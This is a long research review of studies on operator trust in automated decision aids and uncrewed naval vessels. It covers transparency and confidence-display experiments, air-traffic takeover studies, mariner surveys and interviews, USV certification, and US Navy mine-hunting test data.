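Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared low and high transparency and tested whether displaying the software's confidence helps. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied how often the software was right. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants choose the level of transparency. The table gives the effect of higher transparency in each experiment except the second of the two in the 2025 paper.

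| | Displayed confidence (2024) | Varying reliability (2023) | Choosing what to see (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 131 students | 193 students and local residents | 73 students |
| Missions each | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Software reliability | 75% | 65% or 90% | 80% |
| Comparison | Low and high | Medium and high | Low and high |
| Correct advice accepted | 86% and 91% | 88% and 94% | 88% and 92% |
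| Wrong advice rejected | 72% and 73% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 and 10.7 seconds | 18.0 and 13.5 seconds | No significant difference |
| Workload rating | 4.5 and 4.2 out of 10 | 57.6 and 53.0 out of 100 | Not rated separately |

In the 2024 experiment, the software gave 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations per 100 missions. With low transparency, students rejected about ten or eleven of the correct recommendations (disuse) and accepted seven of the wrong ones (misuse). High transparency reduced disuse by about a third, to about seven, and left misuse unchanged.

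Overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, to between 86% and 87%. The students had averaged 83% on practice missions without advice, so advice with low transparency gave them no visible benefit. Even this comparison probably favors the software, because the students were still learning during practice.

In the 2023 experiment, medium transparency showed the final scores but not how the software had adjusted them for the weather. At this level, people succeeded less often on missions with correct advice when the software was less reliable. With high transparency, the difference disappeared. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that the extra detail protects against disuse. But a participant succeeded only by both choosing the recommended vehicle and correctly judging whether the software's information was accurate. Some failures may therefore have come from people who took good advice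 without noticing a harmless error in it.

High transparency did not prevent misuse. Participants who had it rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable software but only 65% of those from the more reliable software, possibly because they checked the more reliable software less carefully. The evidence for this drop is thin. It appeared in a planned comparison, but the overall analysis showed no significant effect of reliability on rejecting wrong advice, and participants with the 90% reliable software each saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

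Even if the drop is real, a navy should want the more reliable software. If wrong recommendations fell from 20 to 5 in every 100, and operators rejected 65% of them instead of 76%, they would accept about two wrong recommendations instead of about five.

The large gain in speed in 2023 depends on what the researchers compared. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students low, medium or high transparency, where low meant no extra information, each with and without a recommendation. Correct decisions averaged 14.2 seconds with low transparency, 19.9 with medium and 15.7 with high. Medium was the slowest, probably because people who wanted to check a final score had to redo the calculation. High transparency was faster than medium but saved no time compared with low.

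The same experiment tested whether people would think harder if the software gave them information without a recommendation. Without one, students judged the accuracy of the information slightly better (94% against 93%) but chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. However, the difference between its effects with and without a recommendation was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations need a recommendation to work.

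### Displaying the software's confidence

A simpler kind of explanation states how sure the software is. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw on each mission whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

On average, students with the labels did no better than students without them, although they did use the labels. They accepted more of the correct advice when the software was highly confident than when it was somewhat confident (91% compared with 87%), but they rejected less of the wrong advice (64% compared with 74%), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

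Advice that is 60% reliable is still better than a coin toss, so the lower reliability label was not a good enough reason to reject a recommendation. It was useful as a cue for when to check the advice. Students spent longer on missions with that label, 12.0 seconds instead of 10.3, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. High transparency, which should have made checking easier, did not change this pattern.

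Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which displaying confidence did help. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve simply by rejecting it. A confidence display is more useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong, but few navies would buy software that often gave such advice.

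### Letting people choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In the first experiment, participants began each mission with six seconds to look over the map and rate the difficulty. They then chose low or high transparency for some missions and had no choice for others.

The 73 participants chose high transparency only 39% of the time, although it carried no penalty. Twelve never chose it and four always did. They mostly chose it for missions they had rated as harder. Labelling a mission high-risk, with a larger loss of bonus for a mistake, made no significant difference to how often they chose it.

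Being able to choose the transparency level didn't make people more accurate than always having low or high transparency, and they rated their workload higher. A second experiment with 88 students removed the six-second preview and grouped the missions by transparency level. Participants chose high transparency 43% of the time. Having the choice again did not improve accuracy, but this time it did not significantly raise workload.

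High transparency did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, even when they had no choice about it. In the second experiment, though, the benefit depended on practice. The transparency levels made no difference in the first 50 missions, but by the last 50, people with high transparency were clearly better than people with low transparency. A navy that tests an explanation display for only an hour could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

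Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments. High transparency improved speed, workload, trust and acceptance of correct advice, but not rejection of wrong advice. This pattern is probably real for the task. However, the group used nearly the same display in all six experiments, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of explanation.

### An explanation that helped and one that didn't

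Other researchers disagree about the size of the benefit. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. But in one vehicle-management experiment by another Australian team, higher transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested two kinds of explanation on a task closer to a USV operator's. American psychology students steered a simulated ship on their own computers. In each of 40 encounters with another ship, software advised them to turn left, turn right or hold course, and they had eight seconds to respond. The rules they learned favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship. Sometimes a left turn was safer, and the software recommended it.

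In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the software took the collision rules into account. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment without this explanation. They also followed less of the wrong advice, 68% instead of 85%. These are the most encouraging results in this group of studies because both kinds of error fell. But the explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had also changed the software so that it did consider the rules, and they compared different groups of students from different years. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, first reporting that it improved and later that it did not.

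In the second experiment, half of 56 students saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. They followed 75% of the advice, compared with 72% for the others, and the data favoured no difference between the groups by about three to one. Students who saw the figure did not manoeuvre more safely or trust the software more than the others.

The confidence figures on the screen may have been part of the problem. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the software's recommendations to turn were right 59% of the time in hard encounters and 100% of the time in easy ones. A student who believed the figures would have doubted advice that was always right in easy encounters. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular display than against displaying confidence in general.

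The students also followed the software less as the encounters got harder, from 81% in easy ones to 64% in hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people might rely on software when they are struggling. They suggest that the students noticed the software's errors and overestimated their own ability.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Pharmer and colleagues also measured the correlation between how much each student trusted the software and how often they followed its advice. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Squaring these figures shows that trust accounted for 20%, 35% and 45% of the differences in compliance. The rest came from other things, such as how confident people were in their own judgement.

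Even these correlations may be unusually high. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected behaviour. The students rated their trust after the session, so some may have inferred it from what they had just done.

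Naval operators whose trust rises after they get a new explanation display may be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both, or may be behaving as before. In the 2024 experiment, high transparency raised trust from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5, but rejection of wrong advice stayed almost the same. Smith and colleagues found that sonar analysts kept using the cues even though their trust fell overnight.

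The timing of a questionnaire can also change its results. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, describes two earlier experiments that reached opposite conclusions about whether an early or a late failure harms trust more. One explanation is that they measured trust differently. Someone who fills in a form after a session may mostly be remembering its last few minutes.

Questionnaires are useful for finding out why operators dislike a system, but measuring whether their trust is calibrated requires counting how often they accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. This takes many cases with known answers, which are easier to produce in a simulator or with recorded data than at sea. With only ten planted errors, an operator who catches seven could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

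### Taking over a task from automation

An operator who receives automated advice has a recommendation to consider, even if they reject it. When software acts by itself and misses something, the operator must notice the failure without a prompt. Researchers call the operator's performance after such a failure "return-to-manual performance".

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students each manage about eight aircraft at a time through three half-hour sessions of simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would come too close and moved one of the aircraft. For the others, the software itself moved the aircraft. Both versions of the software missed the same six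 of 30 conflicts.

Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that it missed, but they were not significantly more likely to leave one unresolved. A USV at 20 knots covers about 125 metres in 12 seconds, which could matter in a harbour but seldom would in open sea. The delay may not be the same for boats.

The result fits the predicted trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure, but it doesn't show that lost situation awareness caused the delay, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness. Students with less automation also had to resolve every conflict themselves, so they got far more practice. But they also intervened more often when aircraft were not going to conflict. A USV operator who did this would make unnecessary turns in front of other ships.

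The students rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. When a student's workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of catching the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the odds fell by a factor of 1.40, and for trust they rose by a factor of 1.36. In the group's previous study, higher trust had gone with slower responses. The new study did not replicate that result or the earlier one for fatigue, although it used the same automation and the same type of students. A system that switched its level of automation according to these ratings would be premature.

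The nearest naval equivalent is a submarine control room task in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022). Participants tracked other vessels, classified them and marked how close each would come. The researchers compared software that recommended an action with software that carried it out, and measured separately whether participants noticed a failure and how well they worked afterwards. The distinction is important for USVs because even an operator who steers well after taking over cannot avoid a collision if they notice the failure too late.

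Keeping a simpler aid running alongside the more automated one may be a safeguard. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) found that this could help in air traffic control when only the more automated system failed, but could do harm when both failed. For a USV with automatic collision avoidance, the simpler aid might be a display that highlights converging ships. It would need its own sensor, because two systems that share a radar would miss the same boats.

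### The first, unexpected failure

In all these experiments, participants knew that the software made mistakes and saw those mistakes repeatedly. A crew whose software has worked for six months lacks that recent experience. In a flight simulation with only one failure, more people detected it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Two failures per session may keep people more alert than one.

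First failures are hard to study because each person can have only one. If 80% of operators noticed a failure with one design and 60% with another, an experiment would need about 80 people per group to have a good chance of detecting even this large difference. That is three times the size of the US Navy's mine company, so researchers use students and repeat the failures.

Experienced operators may also respond differently from students. In one moving simulator, 20 airline pilots did not notice a gradual engine failure any sooner when flying by hand than on autopilot, and there was only marginal evidence that they noticed ice sooner by hand. Unlike the remote operator of a USV, however, a pilot can feel the craft move. *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024) studies the skills that a ship's watch officers would need when an autonomous system fails.

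In an experiment with software that diagnosed faults, people who saw it make wrong diagnoses during training were less complacent afterwards than people who were only told that it could make errors. Navies could do the same in simulators, using failures that resemble those of the real vehicle, to make the first failure at sea less of a surprise.

### From students to naval crews

Some of the effects seen in the students might run in the same direction in naval crews, but the exact scores don't apply to them. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has generally helped experts too, in studies of driving, soldiers' manoeuvres, nuclear plants and ship navigation. They also warn that extra information needs care when a navigator has little time. Experts in such studies often supervise a system and step in if necessary, rather than answering one recommendation after another. The Western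 Australian task ends once the participant has picked a vehicle, so it resembles mission planning more than supervisory control.

Crews would probably have more practice than the students, which should help them use explanations. But students in the 2024 experiment saw 50 wrong recommendations in two hours and learned after each choice whether the software had been right. A mine-hunting crew may never find out that its software missed a mine, which would make it hard to learn when to distrust the software. People also have less reason to check when errors are rare, so the students' 73% rejection rate is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the rate in routine naval work.

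The students' bonus was at most 30 Australian dollars, or about 20 cents per mission in the 2025 experiments. A sailor who could lose a vessel would presumably care more about a wrong choice. The sailor might check the software's advice more carefully, or might follow it because that is easier to defend afterwards. The high-risk label had no effect, but this doesn't settle the question, because an earlier experiment with the same kind of bonus found that people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high.

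An adversary changes the problem more than any of this, because the students could always catch an error by checking the software's calculation against a correct map. If an opponent feeds false positions to a vehicle's sensors, the map will be wrong too. The explanation will match the map, the software may report high confidence, and an operator who checks one against the other will find nothing wrong. An opponent can also save the deception for the moment when it does the most damage, so a low average error rate offers little protection. To test for this, researchers would have to corrupt the map as well as the advice and give participants a separate source, such as a camera or a report from another ship, that could reveal the deception.

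## Surveys, games and interviews about trust

Most participants in the experiments on automated advice were students. Researchers have also studied trust among naval personnel, operators of uncrewed vessels and civilian mariners, using card games, questionnaires, simulated encounters and interviews. Their answers can reveal worries that no experimenter thought to test, expectations that a system may not meet, and gaps in training. The answers are weaker evidence of how people behave on a busy watch, because even in the ship-steering experiments, stated trust explained less than half of the differences in compliance.

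People who doubt a system may still not notice when it fails. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, cites a study of navigation students. Most trusted their systems only slightly, yet they took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty one. A USV at 20 knots covers more than two and a half nautical miles in that time.

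### A NATO wargame about hunting submarines

De Rosa and Strode (2022), in *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game*, describe a wargame they built at a NATO research centre in Italy. They ran it in three exercises, partly online because of the pandemic. The players were military personnel and civilians with backgrounds in maritime operations and autonomy. De Rosa and Strode do not say how many players were in either group.

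Before the game, each player ranked cards by importance, each naming a factor that might affect trust in an uncrewed system. The researchers combined the results into separate military and civilian rankings. Players then decided which forces to deploy as the threat in a scenario grew, and reported which factors had influenced them. At this stage they could also choose practical factors, such as endurance and how long a vehicle takes to deploy.

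| Factor | Military ranking | Civilian ranking | Part in players' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure rate | Near the top | Near the top | Small |
| Operator's situation awareness | Top ten | Top ten | Major |
| Operator's workload | Very low | Top ten | Moderate |
| Predictability | 13th | 3rd | Small |
| Transparency | 14th | 10th | Small |
| Endurance | Not on the cards | Not on the cards | Major |

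Both groups ranked failure rates near the top when sorting cards, but seldom mentioned them when choosing forces. People may care less about failures in practice than in principle. Players may also have assumed that all the vehicles were about equally reliable, so failure rates gave them no reason to prefer one over another. Endurance, by contrast, clearly differs between a crewed frigate and a small UUV.

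Players tended to choose forces that mixed crewed ships and uncrewed vehicles. Uncrewed vehicles could not deploy quickly in a fast-changing situation, so players valued them mainly as an addition to crewed ships. Players also saw uncrewed vehicles as less provocative because they are harder to detect, which could be useful in a crisis. De Rosa and Strode do not report how often players chose each type of force, so it is unclear whether players moved towards crewed ships as the threat grew.

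The military players' low ranking of workload is worrying because an operator with too little to do can lose track of the situation. De Rosa and Strode recommend checking whether this risk is negligible before designers act on the ranking. Six of the military players' top ten factors concerned the operator or the task, including the operator's competence, expertise and experience. Seven of the civilians' top ten concerned how well the machine performs. A developer who asked only engineers what builds trust could therefore spend heavily on the machine and too little on training.

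The military players may have been right about transparency. In *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 articles on decisions shared between people and machines, selected from 932 search results, and added 18 on how automation affects human decisions. The evidence on transparency was mixed. In one study, pilots trusted a flight planner more when it displayed the reasons for its recommendations, but accepted fewer of them. In another, making a system for air traffic controllers more transparent did not change how often they accepted its advice.

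### Meeting a ship with nobody aboard

A USV's safety also depends on how other mariners react to it. *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels* (Conceição, Sousa and colleagues, 2023), a study at the Portuguese Naval School, tested whether navigators manoeuvre differently when they think the other vessel is uncrewed. The 110 participants in the main study were 73 naval cadets, 30 navy personnel, and seven people from merchant shipping, harbour pilotage or leisure sailing.

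Each participant considered six encounters shown in still images of a chart and radar: four crossings, one overtaking and one head-on. The researchers randomly labelled the other vessel as crewed, uncrewed or unknown. They explained the relevant collision rule just before each case, so that differences in knowledge of the rules would matter less. Participants then stated when they would act and what heading and speed they would choose.

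On a five-point scale, average confidence in autonomous ships was 3.2, slightly above the midpoint. Participants gave their highest ratings to the developers' intentions (3.8) and their lowest to their own familiarity with such ships (2.6). Participants' confidence was not significantly related to how they manoeuvred.

The label on the other vessel seemed to affect some decisions, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Each label had only about 37 participants per case. Conceição and colleagues compared the closest distance, the size of the turn and the reaction time in each of six cases, for a total of 18 comparisons. Even if the labels had no effect, about one of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

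The clearest pattern came from a simulator version with 33 participants. On average, they passed closer to vessels labelled crewed than to those labelled uncrewed or unknown, and they took longer before passing the uncrewed and unknown vessels. Conceição and colleagues suggest that participants gave themselves more time and space to assess an unfamiliar situation. This is plausible, but only about 11 people saw each label in each case, and the published tracks are averages without a significance test.

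The researchers ask why people who trust automation would treat an autonomous ship differently. The trust and the caution may not conflict, because a rating of 3.2 is not strong trust and keeping extra distance has little downside in open water. But in a crowded strait, a ship that gives a USV more room may have to move closer to another vessel. Navies may also not want to reveal which of their boats are uncrewed, but other ships would probably be just as wary of a vessel if they didn't know whether it had a crew.

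### What operators describe

For her thesis, Lynch interviewed seven operators of uncrewed surface ships and four specialists in developing, testing or certifying them. Six of the operators had 180 to 600 hours of experience. She does not describe any of the 11 as serving naval personnel, and they discussed a civilian task, surveying a stretch of coast from a remote control centre.

Lynch asked what participants would look at, what they would do and which past experiences they would draw on. She then asked when they might not trust the vessel and what would restore their trust. She sorted the answers by topic and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. Displays came up most often, in 83 passages, followed by monitoring the system (80) and technical conditions such as faults and lost connections (75). Of the passages about technical conditions, 64% were negative. These counts partly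 reflect the questions, because Lynch had asked directly about occasions when people felt distrust.

The incidents are more informative than the counts. One operator lost much of their trust in a vessel because its thruster and communications kept failing at random and nobody could explain why. Another found it harder to trust the other navigation systems after a fault in the receiver that picks up nearby ships' identities and positions. Whether the second case was disuse depends on the cause of the fault. If the systems shared a power supply or radio link, a fault in one would be a good reason to doubt the others.

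One operator recalled being "probably the most stressed I've ever been professionally" while passing through an anchorage with useless cameras. Other participants described losing contact with a vessel, which sometimes led to collisions with navigation buoys. Practice within sight of a vessel could build trust because operators could see how it reacted to the weather.

Lynch derived 41 design and training principles for trust from the interviews, 18 of which matched principles she had already drawn from the questions about decisions. They include:

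- showing how old each piece of information is
- giving operators a second source to check it against, such as a drone that can look at the vessel from above
- explaining what a collision-avoidance system is avoiding and what it will do next
- explaining a failure afterwards and giving operators time to rebuild their trust.

Support for the principles varies widely. Lynch links 27 passages to the need for several sources of information, but only one to explaining what the collision-avoidance system is doing. An idea that only one person raised may still be good, but designers should not assume that operators widely want every principle followed. The interviews also do not show that following the principles would produce calibrated trust. Displaying the age of each position should help an operator who checks it, but only a test can show whether operators would check it while handling an alarm.

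### Predicting errors and team skills

Lynch also predicted the errors operators could make, using documents and software tests rather than interviews. She listed every step in operating one uncrewed vessel during a survey, based on training materials, design documents and observations of the software. Three experts who had operated the prototype corrected the list. Only 55 of the 421 steps belonged to a normal survey, and most of those were checks. The other 366 were responses to faults, bad conditions or other surprises.

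Lynch then went through a standard set of error types for each step, asking which could occur, how likely they were and how much harm they would do. She identified 510 possible errors. In 242 of them, almost half, the operator omits an action or a check, for example by not taking manual control. She rated 94% of the errors as unlikely, but 77 of the 510 could endanger the vessel.

The 510 errors are predictions. Their number depends on how finely the analyst divides the work, and the likelihood ratings came from documents that experts had written about the system. The method is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a display before anyone uses it at sea than for measuring how often operators make mistakes. After grouping similar errors, Lynch proposed design changes for 46 important ones. Many of the changes are prompts or more noticeable alerts. Adding them all could overload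 the operator, so she recommends making the most critical alerts stand out.

The method's predicted errors also did not include loss of communications, because the vessel is designed to stop or go to a safe place by itself and the operator can do little. Yet the people Lynch interviewed had experienced lost connections and their consequences. A navy that relied only on the error analysis could leave lost communications out of its training.

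Lynch drew her list of team skills mainly from existing systems for assessing crews in shipping, aviation, surgery and other fields. She started with 79 observable behaviours for working with people and judged that about two-thirds also applied to working with a machine, some after rewording. She added nine, six of them about trust. For example, an operator should evaluate a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it, and should not rely on a single source of information. A separate list covers the machine, which should detect when its operator is overloaded and offer to take back tasks.

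Two experts involved in training operators reviewed the lists of behaviours. An instructor could use the lists to observe operators during a simulated failure, which would be better evidence than a trust questionnaire. But some of the behaviours are hard to see. For example, an operator who accepts good advice after two seconds may have checked it quickly or not at all.

### What civilian navigators say about AI advice

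Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed students, professionals and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy, a civilian institution in Belgium. The Belgian defence ministry's research institute funded the work, but the researchers mention no military participants. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of a ship's navigation during a shift.

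Participants assessed two traffic situations from still images, first alone and then with advice from a "maritime assistant". The first situation was clear, and the second was more crowded and ambiguous. The researchers prepared the assistant's advice and explanations in advance, and the advice was always correct.

On a five-point scale, the median response to negative statements about the assistant, such as that it was deceptive, was 2, or mild disagreement. The median response to positive statements was 3, or neutral. Trust was almost the same in both situations. It did not differ significantly by age or sea experience, although the age differences in the crowded situation came close to significance. With only 66 people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

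Participants generally said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because most had already interpreted the situation correctly. The survey also can't show whether their trust was calibrated, since the assistant never gave them a reason to reject its advice.

The written comments are more useful. Participants thought the assistant could save time and give young officers confidence, but they also worried about faulty sensors, jamming, false GPS positions and more alarms on the bridge. Several feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. These concerns are specific enough to test. For example, a follow-up study could feed the assistant a false position and count how many participants notice.

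Senior officers may be vulnerable to overreliance too. Lynch cites a study in which 70% of navigation officers failed to notice a drifting gyrocompass while monitoring radar. People who worry that their juniors will rely too much on these systems may not expect to do so themselves.

A much larger survey, also in civilian shipping, found less enthusiasm for autonomy. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, it covered more than 8,000 bridge officers on Norwegian ships. They greatly trusted their autopilots but did not believe that autonomous ships would make shipping safer. This doesn't contradict the Antwerp results, because an assistant leaves the officer in charge, while an autonomous ship may not need one. Bridge officers know the work well, but they also have jobs and status to lose. The survey's size makes it good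 evidence of what they believe, but not of whether autonomous ships would be safer.

### Does command culture hold back large USVs?

General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, said in a speech that the service intends to be "uncrewed wherever possible; crewed only where necessary" (Royal Navy, 2025). Matthew Bell, an officer in the Royal Australian Navy, argues in *The Royal Navy's future Large Uncrewed Surface Vessels and the cultural obstacles to autonomy* (2026) that naval culture may obstruct this more than satellite bandwidth or artificial intelligence. His article was first published by Navy Lookout, a website about the Royal Navy.

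Bell writes that a captain can judge from a short conversation how tired or capable a watch officer is, and that the officer can explain a decision afterwards. Software often can't explain why it classed a contact as hostile. He expects commanders who can't understand a USV's actions to restrict it to low-risk jobs.

Bell's second argument is that commanders will avoid risk until the navy decides "who goes to Court Martial". If a frigate runs aground, its captain's career is effectively over, even if the captain was asleep at the time. But if an autonomous vessel breaks the navigation rules, the fault could lie with the remote operator, the software engineer or the commander who gave the order.

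Bell also fears that remote operators will lose the feel for a vessel that comes from being aboard. Driving into heavy waves may look efficient on a screen, while a sailor aboard would hear the hull slamming and slow down. He suggests that operators spend regular days at sea. One of Lynch's interviewees similarly missed the sound, motion and vibration of a crewed ship. An article by Wavell Room (2025), a British military website, argues that autonomy makes digital literacy and basic mechanical skills more important than traditional naval expertise. The two views are compatible if different team members supply these skills.

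Bell offers an informed opinion, not a study, and he says only that senior officers are likely to have this fear. For *On the Bridges*, Barrett-Pink, Alison and colleagues (2019) asked serving Royal Navy personnel about their automated systems. According to Lynch's summary, personnel underused several systems because they did not trust them. Some did not understand everything the systems could do, which better training might fix. But some systems also did not work as personnel expected, so distrust of those may have been justified.

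Others see unsolved practical problems. The Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed and untested* argues that experiments have not resolved the challenges of operating large uncrewed vessels, particularly where an enemy can interfere with radio signals. The Australian Naval Institute's *Hybrid RN. What could go wrong?* welcomes the Royal Navy's small USVs but calls the step to large ones "the real test". UK Defence Journal's *Hybrid ASW push raises command, comms and legal challenges* reports on a 2026 conference where speakers listed practical problems in using advanced uncrewed vehicles alongside crewed ships to hunt submarines, although a speaker from the defence company QinetiQ said the vehicles were no longer experimental curiosities.

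Together, these articles suggest that a cautious commander's trust may simply match how reliable the systems are, though none was written as a direct reply to Bell. For now, this explanation and the cultural one predict the same behaviour. If a large USV built up a long record of reliable operation in rough seas and under jamming, and commanders still kept it in safe roles, culture would be the better explanation.

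Bell's argument about blame is harder to answer with reliability data. If a USV has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident on each mission, a commander who sends it on 100 missions has an 18% chance of at least one. The navy might accept this risk because nobody is aboard, but a commander whose career would end after an accident might not, even if they trust the vessel as much as they should. Better software would lower the risk, but the navy could also change who takes the blame.

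To do that, it would first have to specify who or what makes which decisions, when, where and under what circumstances. Steve Prest, writing for Forces News, considers this a bigger challenge than the vessels themselves. A wargame like NATO's could then test Bell's claim. Researchers could tell half of a group of serving commanders that they would not be held responsible for software faults, and compare how often each half sent the uncrewed vessel.

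## Sea trials and official test reports

Somebody has to sign for a USV's safety before it goes to sea, which makes Bell's question about blame a practical one. The Royal Navy faced it when NavyX, its team for trying out new technology, added an autonomy package to a standard Pacific 24 boat, creating APAC 24. *Certifying for Operate Safely*, by Baker and Balfour, describes what happened. Balfour was NavyX's naval architect and Baker had worked with the team, so they know the events well, but they also have a stake in their complaint that regulators asked for too much.

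### Supervising and certifying APAC 24

In October 2023, the naval certification authority cleared APAC to run by remote control with nobody aboard, but only for experiments in set areas. When the boat runs with people aboard, its procedures require two people just to supervise. One must be able to press the emergency stop and take the controls, and the other is there in case the first falls overboard or gets hurt.

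Baker and Balfour doubt that such supervisors add much safety. Like Frizell and Weir, they worry that people who only monitor lose their skills, and they cite research on seafarers in support.

When nobody is aboard, the operator has a remote emergency stop, which also shuts off the automation if the link fails. Stopping is sensible in an empty test area, but a boat that stops in front of a ferry creates a new danger. The Royal Navy (2024) reported a week of APAC trials in Portsmouth Harbour, among ferries, warships and private boats, in rough seas and snow. In some runs the boat followed a programmed route, and in others a Royal Marine steered it from a console aboard the ship Patrick Blackett. The Royal Navy credited the boat with avoiding the traffic, but the Marine may have been partly responsible.

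In the safety case for a crewed ship, engineers show that the vessel is sound and the Royal Navy shows that its people can run it safely. With APAC, the people most at risk were on other vessels, and regulators wanted the engineers to show that the boat would not harm them. Baker and Balfour object that this depends mainly on where and how the operators use the boat. They are right that operators choose the area and traffic, but the engineers are surely responsible for how well the boat detects obstacles.

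The regulators who watched APAC's demonstrations had no specific acceptance criteria, although NavyX had set its own for the trial. A commercial certificate from Lloyd's Register helped little because it covers whether a vessel starts and stops on command, but not how far the vessel travels before stopping or how far away it can identify an object. A supervisor also needs these two distances to know when to intervene.

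Baker and Balfour ask whether a lack of trust has led regulators to set higher standards than they would for a crewed vessel. Regulators may be showing calibrated trust when they ask for more evidence, since a frigate benefits from centuries of experience with crewed ships and APAC had almost no comparable experience to draw on. The lack of criteria is harder to defend, because no trial can settle the matter until someone decides what result would be sufficient.

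One proposal is to set minimum standards that vary with a vessel's size and purpose, and to run hundreds of simulations before a few demonstrations at sea. NavyX's plan for autonomous navigation on Patrick Blackett put a certification strategy and checks on sensor data in the first stage, and a remote monitoring centre in the second.

Sources define "degree 3" autonomy differently. APAC's certificate uses the International Maritime Organization's scale, on which degree 3 means remote control with nobody aboard. Janes' *Royal Navy MASTT team charts new autonomy milestone for RNMB Apollo* also reports a "degree 3" trial, by a mine-hunting USV under a shore-based team, but defines the term as a system doing most tasks by itself in certain conditions. The shared label therefore doesn't show whether the two boats' operators did similar work.

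### 38 hours of maintenance for each hour of searching

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has published figures on operating and maintaining the US Navy's uncrewed mine-hunting equipment. From April to August 2015, USS Independence, a littoral combat ship, tested the Remote Minehunting System, an uncrewed vehicle that towed a sonar. The table gives DOT&E's main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
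| Launches | 24 |
| Vehicles recovered aboard the ship | 18 |
| Launches that brought at least some of the expected data back to the ship | 15 |
| Time spent searching | 94 hours |
| Test days spent on repairs instead of mine hunting | About 80 of 132 |
| Average operating time between serious vehicle failures | 17.7 hours (requirement: 75) |
| Maintenance by shore staff, including preparation for the test | 4,123 hours |

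Including the preparation period, the vehicles searched for about 108 hours, so each hour of searching took 38 hours of shore maintenance. The maintenance amounted to about four people working full time for six months. Fan-out formulas leave out this labour. If one operator had run two of these vehicles instead of one, the Navy would have saved one hour at the console for every two hours of searching, but those two hours took about 77 hours of maintenance.

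The crew also asked for outside help 33 times. Sailors lacked the training, manuals, test equipment and tools for anything beyond simple upkeep and minor repairs. When the machine that moves boats around the ship's mission bay failed, work on the water stopped for four days until a technician arrived from Australia.

A second littoral combat ship had a related machinery problem. When the automatic control system lost contact with equipment such as generators, sailors had to run each item separately. This strained a crew that the Navy had kept small because of the automation. The staffing plan also assigned one person to operate both the gun and its camera sight. In practice the job took two people, and the crew did not have enough trained operators to sustain this for long. DOT&E did not publish measurements of fatigue or workload with these findings, but the need for a second operator is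 good evidence that the job was too much for one person.

The Navy cancelled the Remote Minehunting System after what DOT&E called a failed evaluation. The 38-hour figure therefore describes an unusually unreliable vehicle and is not a sound basis for planning with current USVs.

### Launch, recovery and handover

The ship could not recover six vehicles, so support craft towed them to port. On another occasion, the radio link failed during a launch. The crew could neither finish the launch nor bring the vehicle back inside, so the ship returned to port with it hanging from the crane. Propulsion faults on the ship prevented launch and recovery on 15 days, and crane faults prevented them on another 10.

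In one recovery, the crew lost the short-range link and tried to continue with the long-range one. The vehicle suffered damage that took months to repair. The Navy's task force later recommended better instructions and more training in setting up the links and finding faults. An earlier DOT&E report had also named low operator proficiency among the reasons crews struggled to complete a mine clearance from start to finish.

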